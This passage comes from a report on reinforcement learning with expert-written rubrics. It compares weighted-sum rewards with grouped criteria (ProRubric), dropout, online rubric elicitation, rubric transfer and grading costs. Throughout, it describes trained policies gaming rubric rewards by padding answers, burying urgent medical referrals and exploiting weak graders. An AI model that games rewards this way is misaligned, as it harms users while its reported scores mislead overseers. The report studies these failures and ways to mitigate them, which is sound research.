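The obvious suspect is length, since the trained model's answers averaged 11,700 characters and the untrained model's 3,000. The researchers tested this and several other explanations while keeping the wording of the criteria and the weighted sum:

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
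| New weights, with critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Moderate KL penalty (0.01) | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Strong KL penalty (0.04) | 28.4 | 49.3 |

Halving the limit shortened answers by 42% but hardly changed appropriateness. Length may still be part of the cause, because the shorter answers averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice as long as the untrained model's. But other policies in the study wrote even longer answers and scored higher, so length can't be the whole explanation.

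The failure of the new weights is more surprising. In the infant-fever example, a heavier weight on the urgent referral was enough to give the better answer the higher score. Here, tripling the weight of critical criteria did nothing, even though the researchers also removed the weight from duplicates and penalised needless tests. One likely reason is that a buried referral still meets a criterion that requires only a referral, so raising the weight increases the reward without making the referral more prominent.

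A KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting from the starting model. With a coefficient of 0.04, the penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but coverage ended less than two points above the untrained model's. With a coefficient of 0.01, the policy lost most of its gain in coverage and stayed almost as inappropriate as without the penalty.

Appropriateness fell whichever model graded the final answers, but the size of the fall varied. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With GPT-5.6-luna, appropriateness fell from 33.7 to 14.4, and with a model from the training grader's own family it fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. On HealthBench's own test of graders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on an F1 measure), but it did much worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). The evidence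 for a fall is strong, but its exact size is uncertain. Grader errors may also account for some of the fall, since the model from the training grader's family passed many answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed.

### Criteria that must hold together

The paper's remedy, the grouping method introduced earlier, is called Protocol-level Rubrics or ProRubric. If W_k is the combined weight of group k, the reward is

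r = Σ W_k × g_k / Σ W_k

where g_k is 1 if the answer meets every criterion in the group and 0 otherwise. In the infant-fever rubric, the group with the referral, the danger signs and the baby's age has a weight of 5 and the group of minor items a weight of 4, so answer B beats answer A by 5/9 to 4/9.

Grouping also changes what the policy gains by improving on one criterion. If the policy meets the criteria independently of one another, the gain from raising the probability of meeting criterion i is proportional to

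(W_k / Σ W) × product of the probabilities of meeting the group's other criteria

Suppose the policy gives the referral in 10% of answers, lists danger signs in 80% and asks the age in 50%. The formula gives 5/9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.22 for the referral and 5/9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 for the age. The same improvement therefore raises the reward five times as much for the referral as for the age, compared with three times under the weighted sum. But if the policy already includes each minor item in 90% of answers, the figure for each is 4/9 × 0.9³ = 0.32. Grouping can therefore create a strong incentive to perfect the minor items, even though the policy has little left to gain there.

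The failure clauses can catch faults that grouping alone misses. Suppose answer C meets every criterion but puts the referral after a page of advice on room temperature. With grouping alone, C scores 9/9. Adding the clause "fails if the referral is hard to find" lowers C's score to 4/9, below B's.

A language model does the grouping once, before training, and rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends with the failure clause. The grader then gives one verdict per paragraph, and the optimiser needs no changes.

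The paper gives the example of a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original 32 criteria became four groups: recognising the emergency (a weight of 59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the tests to expect (36) and communicating clearly (20). An answer that fails only the emergency group still gets 174 of 233 points, or 75%, while one that fails only the group about causes gets 49%. The groups are still combined by a weighted sum, so the problem from the infant example now occurs between groups. An answer that sends the patient straight to hospital but doesn't tell them to avoid eating and drinking also gets no credit for recognising the emergency. A doctor should therefore check both the group weights and the conditions that make a group fail.

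### A partial recovery

ProRubric's answer to "My baby has a fever" was half as long as the answer from ordinary rubric training and met both of the physicians' criteria. But although ProRubric's coverage reached 35.0, its appropriateness was 36.8, still 17 points below the untrained model's, and its answers still averaged 9,800 characters.

The paper defends the method by pointing out that the untrained model scores well on appropriateness partly because it gives cautious answers that leave out most of what the prompt-specific criteria require. Whether more coverage is worth the drop in appropriateness depends on the reader. When graders compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answer over the untrained model's in about two-thirds of the pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

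Among variants of the method, grouping the original criteria without rewriting them scored 34.9, and using the rewritten groups without failure clauses scored 34.5. The failure clauses added about two points, which is no more than the spread between training runs. Giving partial credit within groups scored 36.3, which was as good as the all-or-nothing rule. Putting all the criteria into one group scored 36.9 but made the reward sparse, because in about two-thirds of the sampled groups of answers, every answer received the same reward.

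Combining ProRubric with the moderate KL penalty gave perhaps the most useful compromise. It scored 30.5 on coverage and 48.0 on appropriateness, with answers averaging 4,900 characters. The weighted sum scored lower on both with the same penalty. The researchers use this run mainly to show that ProRubric keeps its lead, but a hospital might well prefer this model to their main version.

### Where the harm was absent or disputed

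The study repeated the test in science, general dialogue and writing. Because the physicians' criteria don't apply there, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored answers in all four domains on whether they addressed the main request first, suited the user's situation, left out unhelpful or repeated material, and separated what is known from what is uncertain. The second and third columns give the change from the untrained model. The last two show how often graders without a rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the weighted sum, excluding ties.

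| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric | Untrained preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred by GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Writing improved on every measure, and the researchers cannot fully explain why. In dialogue, both graders preferred the trained model overall even though its answers contained more redundant material. In science, the two graders disagreed almost completely. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra content worth the length, whereas GPT-5.6-luna did not. People would probably disagree too. A researcher surveying a field, for example, may want every method listed. On a benchmark of such questions, the weighted sum scored 62.9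 and ProRubric scored 61.1.

The kind of criterion may explain part of the pattern. Many medical criteria require only a mention, so a policy can meet them by naming things. Science criteria often require a derivation, and in 195 of 300 science answers, naming another item left the reward unchanged. But the science rubrics also had far fewer criteria (7.5 on average, compared with 27 to 32) and included penalties, so the study can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's design. The study did not test law or finance. A legal memo needs thorough analysis, as a science answer does, but a client can also miss a deadline that appears late in a long memo.

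### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* can leave any criterion inactive, so a trick that satisfies only that criterion earns reward less often.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini for the training reward and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to regrade test answers against other rubrics. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the hardest part of HealthBench and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA, a test of research questions. These gains came from a slower decline rather than a higher peak. Without dropout, the ResearchQA score peaked at 67.5%, so stopping there would have beaten continuing with dropout by about ten points. However, the training grader's score does not indicate when to stop.

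Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so the shared requirement disappears 50% of the time. It scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across two subjects and three model sizes. Nearly all of these comparisons used one run per setting.

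Dropout can't supply a missing criterion. Averaged over many steps, it rewards the same things as the full rubric, apart from a change of scale. It can also drop the urgent referral criterion like any other, so on some steps the infant rubric would favour answer A even more strongly. The paper suggests never dropping certain criteria but does not test this.

### Adding criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) presents OnlineRubrics, a method that fills gaps in a rubric as they appear during training. At each step, it pairs answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version. A language model lists meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. The method removes duplicates, adds about eight criteria to the prompt's rubric, and then calculates the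 reward. For example, if the policy has begun to praise its own advice, the comparison can reveal this, and a new criterion can reward answers that don't.

Rezaei and colleagues motivate the method with a bound on the error that omitted criteria cause:

distance between the true and the estimated update ≤ S × Σ |weights of the omitted criteria|

Here S measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters. If a rubric omits "puts the referral first" (a weight of 3) and "avoids needless tests" (2), the omitted weights sum to 5, and adding the first criterion lowers the sum to 2. The bound gives the worst case, so lowering it doesn't guarantee a better update. It also assumes that the added criteria are correct and that true quality is a weighted sum, an assumption ProRubric rejects.

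The experiments started from human-written rubrics. On test questions in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, models trained with the fixed rubrics scored 39.2 on experts' criteria, and those trained with OnlineRubrics scored 41.5. Generating extra criteria from single answers gave 40.9, so comparing answers added little on these questions. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, but after a correction for length it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. Longer answers evidently account for much of the improvement, although some of the new criteria discouraged padding, such as one that rewarded avoiding "over-enumeration". None of these tests used medical or legal questions.

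A developer can also look for gaps before training starts, as Tkachenko and colleagues do with *Rubricon*, in which models repair the rubric. They compare the repaired rubrics with experts' rankings, but this doesn't establish how well the rubrics work when a policy trains on them for hundreds of steps, because the policy may find faults that those models missed.

### Missing criteria or additive scoring

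Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that fail to mention important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum, which lets easy points make up for a missed decision. One experiment in the second paper's appendix bears directly on the question. The researchers added a single criterion to every rubric, which asked whether the answer responds to the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. The table gives appropriateness on the physicians' criteria:

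| How the reward combines criteria | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding the criterion to the weighted sum gained 8.2 points, and grouping the original criteria without rewriting them gained 8.9. The two diagnosed problems therefore account for similar amounts of the loss, and making both changes recovers more than making either one alone.

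Both comparisons are imperfect. The added criterion rewards nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so training on it partly prepares the policy for the test. The grader also applied the criterion badly, mostly penalising length. It failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, 81.7% after the researchers inserted extra rubric terms, and only 57.1% after they deleted the key sentence.

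The evidence against the weighted sum has a similar weakness. ProRubric's failure clauses cover faults missing from the original rubric, so they also fill gaps. A grader that gives one overall score can mark an answer down for rambling even if no criterion covers it. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them is the purest test of additive scoring. This worked in medicine and dialogue, but in science it recovered only 2.6 of the 11.2 points lost, and rewriting the groups helped considerably more.

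It seems sensible for someone writing a medical rubric to do both, adding criteria for faults such as padding and buried advice, then grouping the critical decision with the facts that support it. But the best combination in the table is still ten points below the untrained model. Fine-tuning on example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and also beat ordinary rubric training on HealthBench overall. Picking good answers with a rubric did far less harm here than training a policy to maximise the rubric's score.

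## How far expert criteria carry over to other cases

No developer can pay for a rubric for every question users ask, so some of what experts write has to work beyond the cases they had in mind. A hospital might score answers to one patient with another patient's criteria, use a grader trained on chemistry answers to mark medical ones, or train a model on a few hundred rubrics and hope its answers improve on questions that no rubric covers. Success at one of these is weak evidence that the others will work. For example, a rubric about break clauses in a lease is useless for scoring advice on divorce, but a model trained on it may still learn to put deadlines first.

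### The right criterion for the wrong patient

Suppose two people write that they feel dizzy when they stand up. One is a healthy man of 25 who has had diarrhoea since yesterday. The other is a woman of 78 with heart failure, whose doctor has limited her fluid intake. An expert's rubric for the man gives 4 points for advising him to drink more fluids, 2 for advising him to stand up slowly and 2 for listing warning signs.

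If a developer reuses this rubric for the woman, an answer that tells her to drink more and includes the other two items gets 8/8. An answer that includes the same two items but tells her to keep to her limit and call her heart clinic today gets 4/8. If these are the only answers in the group, their advantages are +1 and −1, so training reinforces the harmful advice. This happens even though the grading was accurate and every criterion was right for the man.

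The expert could have worded the criterion about fluids differently:

| Criterion | Right for the man | Right for the woman | What the grader has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises drinking more | Yes | No | Whether the advice is there |
| Gives suitable advice on fluids | Yes | Yes | Which advice is suitable |
| Advises drinking more, or keeping to the limit if a doctor has set one | Yes | Yes | Whether the patient has a limit |

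The vague wording fits both patients because it leaves the medical judgement to the grader, which may lack the knowledge to make it. The conditional wording keeps the judgement with the expert, but only for exceptions the expert foresees. It would still be wrong for a patient with kidney failure if the message doesn't mention their limit.

### One generic rubric for every prompt

Gunjal and colleagues tested the least specific kind of criteria with the generic rubric mentioned earlier, which trained a weaker model than case-specific rubrics did. Its four equally weighted criteria were that the answer is correct, covers the essential parts of the question, is concise and meets the user's practical needs. They attribute the weaker result to generic criteria missing what a particular prompt requires and the mistakes common in answers to it.

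That is plausible, but the two sets of criteria differed in more than how specific they were. The case-specific rubrics came from reference answers. In the sodium bicarbonate example, the rubric gives the recommended dose, so the grader, GPT-4o-mini, only has to look for it. With the criterion "contains correct information", it has to judge the dose without being given the right one. Four equally weighted criteria also allow only five different rewards, so many of the 16 answers in a group will tie.

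*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared more levels of detail, though only for grading. Several Qwen models had to score a physician's answer to a HealthBench conversation above a bad answer. They graded without a rubric, with 5 broad criteria such as accuracy and completeness, with 37 criteria that many conversations share, or with the physicians' criteria for that conversation. The conversation-specific criteria gave the highest accuracy, and the 37 shared criteria also beat having no rubric. Broader criteria often produced ties because the graders marked them as met by both answers.

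The test somewhat favours specific criteria. To produce each bad answer, Dhole gave a language model the conversation and criteria from unrelated conversations, and told it to follow those criteria. Such an answer is likely to fail the conversation's own criteria but could easily seem complete and well written. Real answers from a policy in training would differ from each other less obviously.

Shared criteria can work better than these results imply when the prompts are similar enough. The four criteria for search queries at Vanguard worked because every query had the same purpose. On HealthBench, Motwani and colleagues gradually introduced 13 general criteria, which worked about as well as a separate rubric for each prompt. However, those criteria came from HealthBench's own rubrics, so they already fitted the kinds of conversation in the test.

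### One rubric for six financial cases

Much professional work follows a procedure that stays the same while the facts change. *FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such procedures. Its 120 tasks are divided into 20 groups of six, and the tasks in each group share one 100-point rubric.

The cases are deliberately different. In the group on insurance payouts, one case is a standard calculation, another involves a hospital stay that does not qualify, and a third involves repeated claims that reach the coverage limit. A criterion that required a particular sum would fit only one case. The rubrics instead score the steps of the procedure and whether the case files, which the grader receives, support the conclusion. The rubric for analysing financial statements has 27 criteria for the task and 5 for the quality of the report. Its rules specify when a criterion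 applies, how much numerical error is acceptable and which failures are critical.

One expert drafts the rubric, and a second applies it to all six cases to look for missing steps or criteria that don't fit. This directly tests whether the criteria carry over, but only across six cases that the experts chose themselves. A developer could use the same test for other kinds of work. For example, a law firm could try a draft rubric on six leases with different break clauses before using it on hundreds.

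A grader can apply these shared rubrics consistently. A financial expert and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 separately scored 120 reports. Their scores differed by 1.6 points on average and never by more than 5, with an intraclass correlation of 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement). This result can't be compared directly with the much lower agreement between experts on single criteria in PRBench, because errors on separate criteria partly cancel out in a total. The study also used only one expert. Because the expert and the agent used the same rubric, their agreement isn't evidence that the rubric contains the right criteria.

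Deng and colleagues also tested whether feedback on one case helps an agent with the next. After each task, the agent received comments on where it had lost points and wrote notes to its memory. Across four agent systems, scores were 9.3 to 19.4 points higher than when the researchers wiped the memory before every task. The gains were 6.1 to 8.7 points larger on the last three cases of a procedure than on the first three, as one would expect if the agents were learning the procedure.

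However, the comments came from the same rubric that scored the next case. An agent could improve by noting what earns points, such as a section on related parties, without becoming a better analyst. Scores from a second expert's independently written rubric would help show whether its analysis had improved. The underlying model's weights also did not change, so the result does not establish that reinforcement learning on shared rubrics would carry over as well.

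### Principles that a model turns into criteria

An expert can also write principles and leave the criteria for each case to a model. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, use a set of general principles and an optional set for each domain. The grader sees a question and two answers, lists the important differences between them, and writes weighted criteria that follow the principles and address those differences. It then compares the answers on each criterion k with a verdict v_k from −2 to 2. The overall preference is

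s = Σ w_k × v_k / Σ w_k

If one answer is much better (+2) on a criterion of weight 3 and slightly worse (−1) on one of weight 1, the weighted average favours it by (3 × 2 − 1 × 1) / 4 = 1.25.

To adapt the principles to a domain, the team compares the grader's choices with human preferences on a small set of pairs and looks for recurring mistakes. They add, delete or reword principles, avoiding rules that would fix only one case, and check each change on pairs they had set aside. Experts review and approve the edits before they take effect. For example, if the grader kept favouring confident medical answers, the team might add a principle about stating what is uncertain. The grader would then turn that principle into different criteria for the man and the woman in the earlier example.

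The domain principles had a small measured benefit, raising agreement with users' votes from 80.9% to 82.3% on about 1,200 Chinese-language pairs, a difference of roughly 17 pairs. The team saw no benefit on three other benchmarks, which test more objective qualities such as factual accuracy and correct code. The team concludes that domain principles are worth the effort where preferences are varied and subjective.

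This advice doesn't transfer easily to medicine or law. The 1,200 pairs cover more than 40 categories, including medical consultation and financial advice, but the labels are ordinary users' votes, which can't show whether an expert's principles help the grader recognise correct medical advice. For the three objective benchmarks, the grader may already have had most of the knowledge it needed, which is less likely in a specialised field.

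Other parts of the system mattered more. Replacing the refined general principles with the original draft lowered agreement with users' votes to 74.6%. When the grader wrote its criteria from the question alone, agreement was 75.5%. So principles seem to carry over better when the model also has the answers it must compare. This fits the poor results in RubricBench, where models also wrote criteria from the request alone.

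### Borrowing rubrics from similar cases

Dhole proposes a cheaper way to reuse experts' work without new principles. For each new question, a search model finds 20 similar questions that already have physicians' rubrics. A language model with 14 billion parameters uses these examples to write a rubric for the new question. Because the physicians' criteria serve only as examples, the new rubric can differ from them where the case does.

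To test the method, Dhole scored physicians' answers to 300 HealthBench conversations using both generated rubrics and the physicians' own. The rank correlation measures how similarly the two sets of rubrics ordered the answers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Source of the rubric | Rank correlation | Average score of the physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model without examples | 0.426 | −0.035 |
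| Model with random examples | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| Model fine-tuned on physicians' rubrics | 0.457 | 0.287 |
| Model with examples from similar cases | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| Physicians | 1 | 0.366 |

The physicians' answers had a negative average score under the rubrics written without examples. A sample rubric shows one possible reason. It was for a question from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. All five criteria with negative weights describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency, so an answer would lose points for meeting them. In the rubric written with retrieved examples, only one of the five negative criteria had this fault.

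Random examples can teach a model to match a criterion's wording to the sign of its weight, and they brought the average score close to the physicians'. The fairest measure of what similar cases add is therefore the rise in correlation from 0.466 to 0.545. Even with this improvement, the generated rubrics often ranked answers differently from the physicians'.

Retrieval also brought in advice that didn't fit. The rubric for the woman in labour gave 7 points for recommending a birth plan, which would suit someone weeks from delivery and may have come from such a case. The physicians' rubric deducted 10 points for suggesting manoeuvres that a woman in labour cannot perform on herself, but neither generated rubric covers this.

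Rubrics written without examples had no close match for 56.4% of physicians' criteria, and retrieval reduced this share to 41.2%. But the share of criterion pairs that largely repeated each other rose from 12.6% to 17.0%. In the labour example, an answer gains 10 points for advising urgent transfer and loses 10 for failing to stress it, so this advice makes a 20-point difference. Here the duplication favours the most important advice, but it could just as well double the weight of a minor item.

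The man and the woman with dizziness have nearly identically worded questions, so a search by similarity could easily retrieve the man's rubric for the woman. A developer could reduce this risk by searching on age, diagnoses and medicines as well as the question. Dhole did not train a policy on retrieved rubrics, so it is unknown how much such errors would affect training.

### A grader trained on science and tested on medicine

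A grader's skill may carry over to other cases more easily than the criteria do. When a criterion contains the correct dose, checking an answer against it takes careful reading more than medical knowledge. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

The grader combines a small language model with a simple linear classifier. The model processes the question, the answer and one criterion, and the classifier uses the model's internal representation of the last token to estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion. The classifier was trained on verdicts from GPT-4o, while the language model stayed unchanged. On science answers, this grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.835 against GPT-4o's verdicts, compared with only 0.443 when the same model wrote its verdicts out. The small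 model's internal representation evidently contains information about the criterion that its written verdicts do not reliably reflect.

Xie and colleagues then trained one version on science and another on medicine, and tested both versions in each field. The last two columns compare each answer's total rubric score with the total from GPT-4o's verdicts.

| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 | Average error in total score | Correlation of total scores |
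|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Medicine | 0.782 | 0.140 | 0.620 |
| Science | Medicine | 0.718 | 0.091 | 0.789 |
| Science | Science | 0.754 | 0.187 | 0.720 |
| Medicine | Science | 0.702 | 0.240 | 0.580 |

The grader trained on science scored 0.064 below the one trained on medicine when applying medical criteria, and the medical grader trailed by 0.052 on science criteria. By this measure, most of the skill carried over, but training in the field being graded still helped.

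The science-trained grader's total scores were closer to GPT-4o's in both fields, even in medicine, where it got more individual verdicts wrong. This may be because macro-F1 depends on the grader's threshold between met and not met, while the totals use the probabilities directly. A badly placed threshold would then make some verdicts wrong without harming the totals. The totals may matter more for GRPO, which compares total rewards within a group. However, the team measured the totals across fixed answers and did not use the transferred grader to train a medical policy.

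The test's two fields also have rubrics and labels that were made in similar ways. Both sets of rubrics come from *Rubrics as Rewards*, where similar language models wrote them in the same format, and GPT-4o supplied the labels for both. A hospital's own rubrics could look quite different. The test also measures agreement with GPT-4o rather than with doctors. The researchers checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels themselves, but that sample came from general prompts.

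Changing who writes the answers may affect a grader's accuracy as much as changing the field. When two other language models wrote the science answers, the grader's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. The policy's style changes in a similar way during reinforcement learning, so a grader can become less accurate even within the same field.

Labelling a few cases in the new field may work better than relying on transfer. In science, the grader reached 0.805 with labels for 100 training questions and 0.834 with labels for 1,000. With two answers per question and about 7.5 criteria per answer, 100 questions require roughly 1,500 verdicts. If medicine is similar, a developer could have specialists check that many verdicts and avoid depending on GPT-4o's medical judgement.

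### Training on expert rubrics and testing elsewhere

A model does not need the rubric after training, so it can also improve on tasks where the criteria would not apply. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of the 1,000 training prompts in *ComplexConstraints* and kept the rest for testing. Each prompt had 10 to 40 expert criteria, and the reward was the share that GPT-5-mini marked as met.

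On the held-out prompts, the share of criteria the model met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% met by an untrained model from the same family about 60 times its size. The held-out prompts have their own criteria, so the model could not have learned them directly. But the same process produced the criteria for both the training and held-out prompts, and the two sets probably have many patterns in common.

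Two benchmarks from other research groups are a harder test. The figures are the share of tasks passed.

| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2% | 36.6% | 8.4 |
| Following a single message | 34.1% | 40.1% | 6.0 |
| Following standing instructions from the developer | 22.5% | 34.9% | 12.4 |
| Using context from earlier messages | 28.8% | 35.9% | 7.1 |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1% | 51.2% | 10.1 |
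| Keeping to earlier instructions | 23.6% | 45.7% | 22.1 |
| Staying consistent with its own earlier answers | 33.5% | 44.0% | 10.5 |

The two overall gains in the table are not measured the same way as the gain on held-out prompts. A model can meet many more criteria without passing many more tasks, so the smaller overall gains are not evidence that a third or half of the benefit was lost in transfer.

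Every training prompt was a single message, but the largest gains came in conversations with several messages. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep track of many requirements at once, whether they arrive together or one at a time, but they have not tested this directly.

Better instruction retention would be useful in specialised fields. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy at the start of a conversation, a model with this skill is more likely to take it into account ten messages later. Avoiding co-amoxiclav also requires knowing that it contains a penicillin, which nothing in the training teaches. The training prompts fall into seven categories, none of which is medicine or law. Business writing makes up 39% of the prompts and scheduling 22%, and the rest are tasks such as sorting data and making personal plans.

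The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from the experts, because Mehta and colleagues did not train the same model on generated rubrics or with another kind of reward. They point out that another project gained only 6.7 points on AdvancedIF with generated rubrics, but acknowledge that it started from a different model and trained it differently. All the results come from a single training run.

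GLM 4.6, a much larger model with 355 billion parameters, showed similar transfer after training on expert rubrics in CoreCraft, a simulated company where it used software tools to handle customer support. It improved by 7.4 points on a separate test of retail customer service and by 6.8 points on Toolathlon, whose 108 tasks include managing servers and synchronising databases. The Toolathlon gain amounts to about seven more tasks solved. The share of tasks that the model solved on all three attempts rose from 9.3% to 17.6%, which suggests that it also became more reliable. These gains again concern ways of working, such as planning steps and checking results, more than subject knowledge.

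There is less evidence that subject knowledge improves. Xie and colleagues used their small grader to train a model on science rubrics, and the model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which uses an answer key instead of a rubric grader, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. But this gain is only about ten more correct answers, and the test covers the same sciences as the training.

### When training makes other answers worse

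Rubric training can also lower performance on measures it doesn't reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training with the weighted sum as the reward lowered both the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, as described earlier, and accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The improvement on the training rubrics did not carry over to these tests, even though all of them cover medicine.

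The contrast with *ComplexConstraints* may arise because the criteria reward different things in the two studies. A business-writing prompt lists its requirements, and an answer that meets them all is usually good. A patient's message states almost no requirements, so a long answer can meet dozens of criteria and still make the most important advice hard to find. The two studies also used different rubrics and graders, and nobody has isolated the cause.

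In the medical study, testing on new prompts with the same kind of rubric would have shown only the improvement. The decline appeared on criteria that training had never used and on questions with an answer key. To check for a similar decline, a developer of a legal assistant could ask lawyers who had not seen the training rubrics to write criteria for a few dozen new questions, including some from areas of law left out of training.

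## What expert signal costs

A developer may need 360 to 720 hours of lawyers' time to write criteria for three dozen new test questions, if the work goes at ProfBench's pace. The developer also has to check that a grader applies the criteria correctly, pay for its grading during training, and revise the criteria when the law changes.

### Hours and pay

Deng and colleagues report that FinEvo-Bench took about 1,200 person-hours for 120 tasks, or 10 hours a task. Six tasks share each rubric, so this is 60 hours per rubric, but much of that time went on selecting real cases, removing personal details, assembling 775 input files, writing reference answers and having experts review one another's work. The total doesn't show how many hours went on the rubrics themselves.

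Sharing a rubric across tasks saves time even if the cases take a long time to prepare. If writing and reviewing one rubric for six tasks took 12 of the 60 hours, that would be 2 hours per task. Six separate rubrics of the same length would take 72 hours.

ProfBench's 80 tasks took annotators 10 to 20 hours each, or 800 to 1,600 hours in total. That is between 20 and 40 minutes for each of the roughly 2,450 criteria, including the time to write the prompts and mark three reports per task. These figures seem to exclude the reviewers' time.

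Wang and colleagues say the pay is well above minimum wage, and often higher than what full-time employees in the same professions earn per hour. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, FinEvo-Bench would have cost $120,000, and a training set of 1,000 tasks at 10 hours each would cost $1 million.

Simpler tasks should take less time, since a patient's question with ten criteria doesn't need a folder of financial statements or a report of several pages. For a rubric with 20 criteria and no case files, a plausible guess is three hours to write, one to review and one to test with the grader, or $500 in total.

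### Checking the criteria and the grader

Review time adds up because experts have to check every criterion. The independent experts who checked PRBench had 19,356 criteria to accept or reject, which would take about 320 hours at one minute each.

Testing criteria with a grader takes longer. If the flip test that Mehta and colleagues recommend takes three minutes per criterion, a set of 1,000 prompts with 19 criteria each needs 950 hours, or $95,000 at $100 an hour. A developer could test only the criteria with the highest weights, but would have to accept more errors in the others.

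Choosing the grader also takes expert time. To compare graders for PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts mark two models' answers to 101 tasks. Tasks averaged 17.6 criteria, so this required about 7,100 expert verdicts, which would cost nearly $12,000 at one minute each. The smaller o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as GPT-4.1 did (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.603 against 0.605), and the team chose it because it was cheaper. A test like this can save more than it costs if it lets a developer use a cheaper grader for a million verdicts.

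### Counting the grader's verdicts

The number of verdicts in a training run is

verdicts = prompts × answers per prompt × criteria per answer × passes through the prompts

Grading cost about $12 in a small training run that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for grading with rubrics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 321 prompts, with 8 answers per prompt and an average of 7.44 criteria. Five passes took 50 training steps and required roughly 321 × 8 × 7.44 × 5 ≈ 95,500 verdicts, so each verdict cost just over a hundredth of a cent.

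The $12 bought only a modest improvement. The average rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, the best of ten checkpoints. The researchers used the same prompts to choose that checkpoint. When they generated new answers and used a different grader, the gain was 0.023, which could be due to chance. The best checkpoint came halfway through the run, so about half of the grading money went on later steps that did not improve the validation score further.

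An expert field may need a larger run. With 1,000 prompts, 16 answers per prompt, 20 criteria per answer and three passes, the grader gives 960,000 verdicts. ProfBench measured the price and accuracy of more than 40 graders on half of its 7,347 expert verdicts. The table uses each grader's price per verdict from that test to estimate the cost of the larger run. Macro-F1 measures agreement with the experts.

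| Grader | Price for half of ProfBench | Macro-F1 | Price for 960,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $41.46 | 79.2 | about $10,800 |
| GPT-4.1 | $11.31 | 76.3 | about $3,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $2.26 | 76.4 | about $590 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.70 | 78.7 | about $180 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $0.56 | 67.9 | about $150 |

Price and accuracy were only weakly linked among these models, though the models and prices date from 2025. GPT-OSS-120B, which reasoned at length only about physics, chemistry and style, came within half a point of Gemini 2.5 Pro at under 2% of the price. GPT-4.1-nano was a false economy because its errors depended heavily on which model had written the report. It scored OpenAI o3's reports 14.5 points lower than the experts did, but Grok 4's only 0.7 points lower.

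Even the most expensive grader in the table costs far less than the experts. At $500 each, 1,000 rubrics cost $500,000, or 46 times as much as grading with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once a developer has paid experts to write the criteria, it makes little sense to use a weak grader to save a few thousand dollars, because a policy readily learns to exploit one.

### Grading all the criteria in one call

A grader can mark each criterion in a separate call or all of them in one call. In the larger run, marking them together reduces the number of calls from 960,000 to 48,000. The price falls by a smaller proportion, because the grader still writes the same number of verdicts.

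Suppose the instructions, question and answer take up 1,600 tokens, each criterion takes 40, and each verdict with a short explanation takes 50. Suppose also that a token the grader writes costs four times as much as one it reads. The costs of grading one answer on 20 criteria, in units of one input token, are:

| Method | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate calls | 32,800 | 4,000 | 36,800 |
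| 20 separate calls with caching | 5,440 | 4,000 | 9,440 |
| One call | 2,400 | 4,000 | 6,400 |

Caching means the provider stores the repeated text and charges less for it, here a tenth of the normal price. One call costs 83% less than separate calls at full price, but only 32% less than separate calls with caching.

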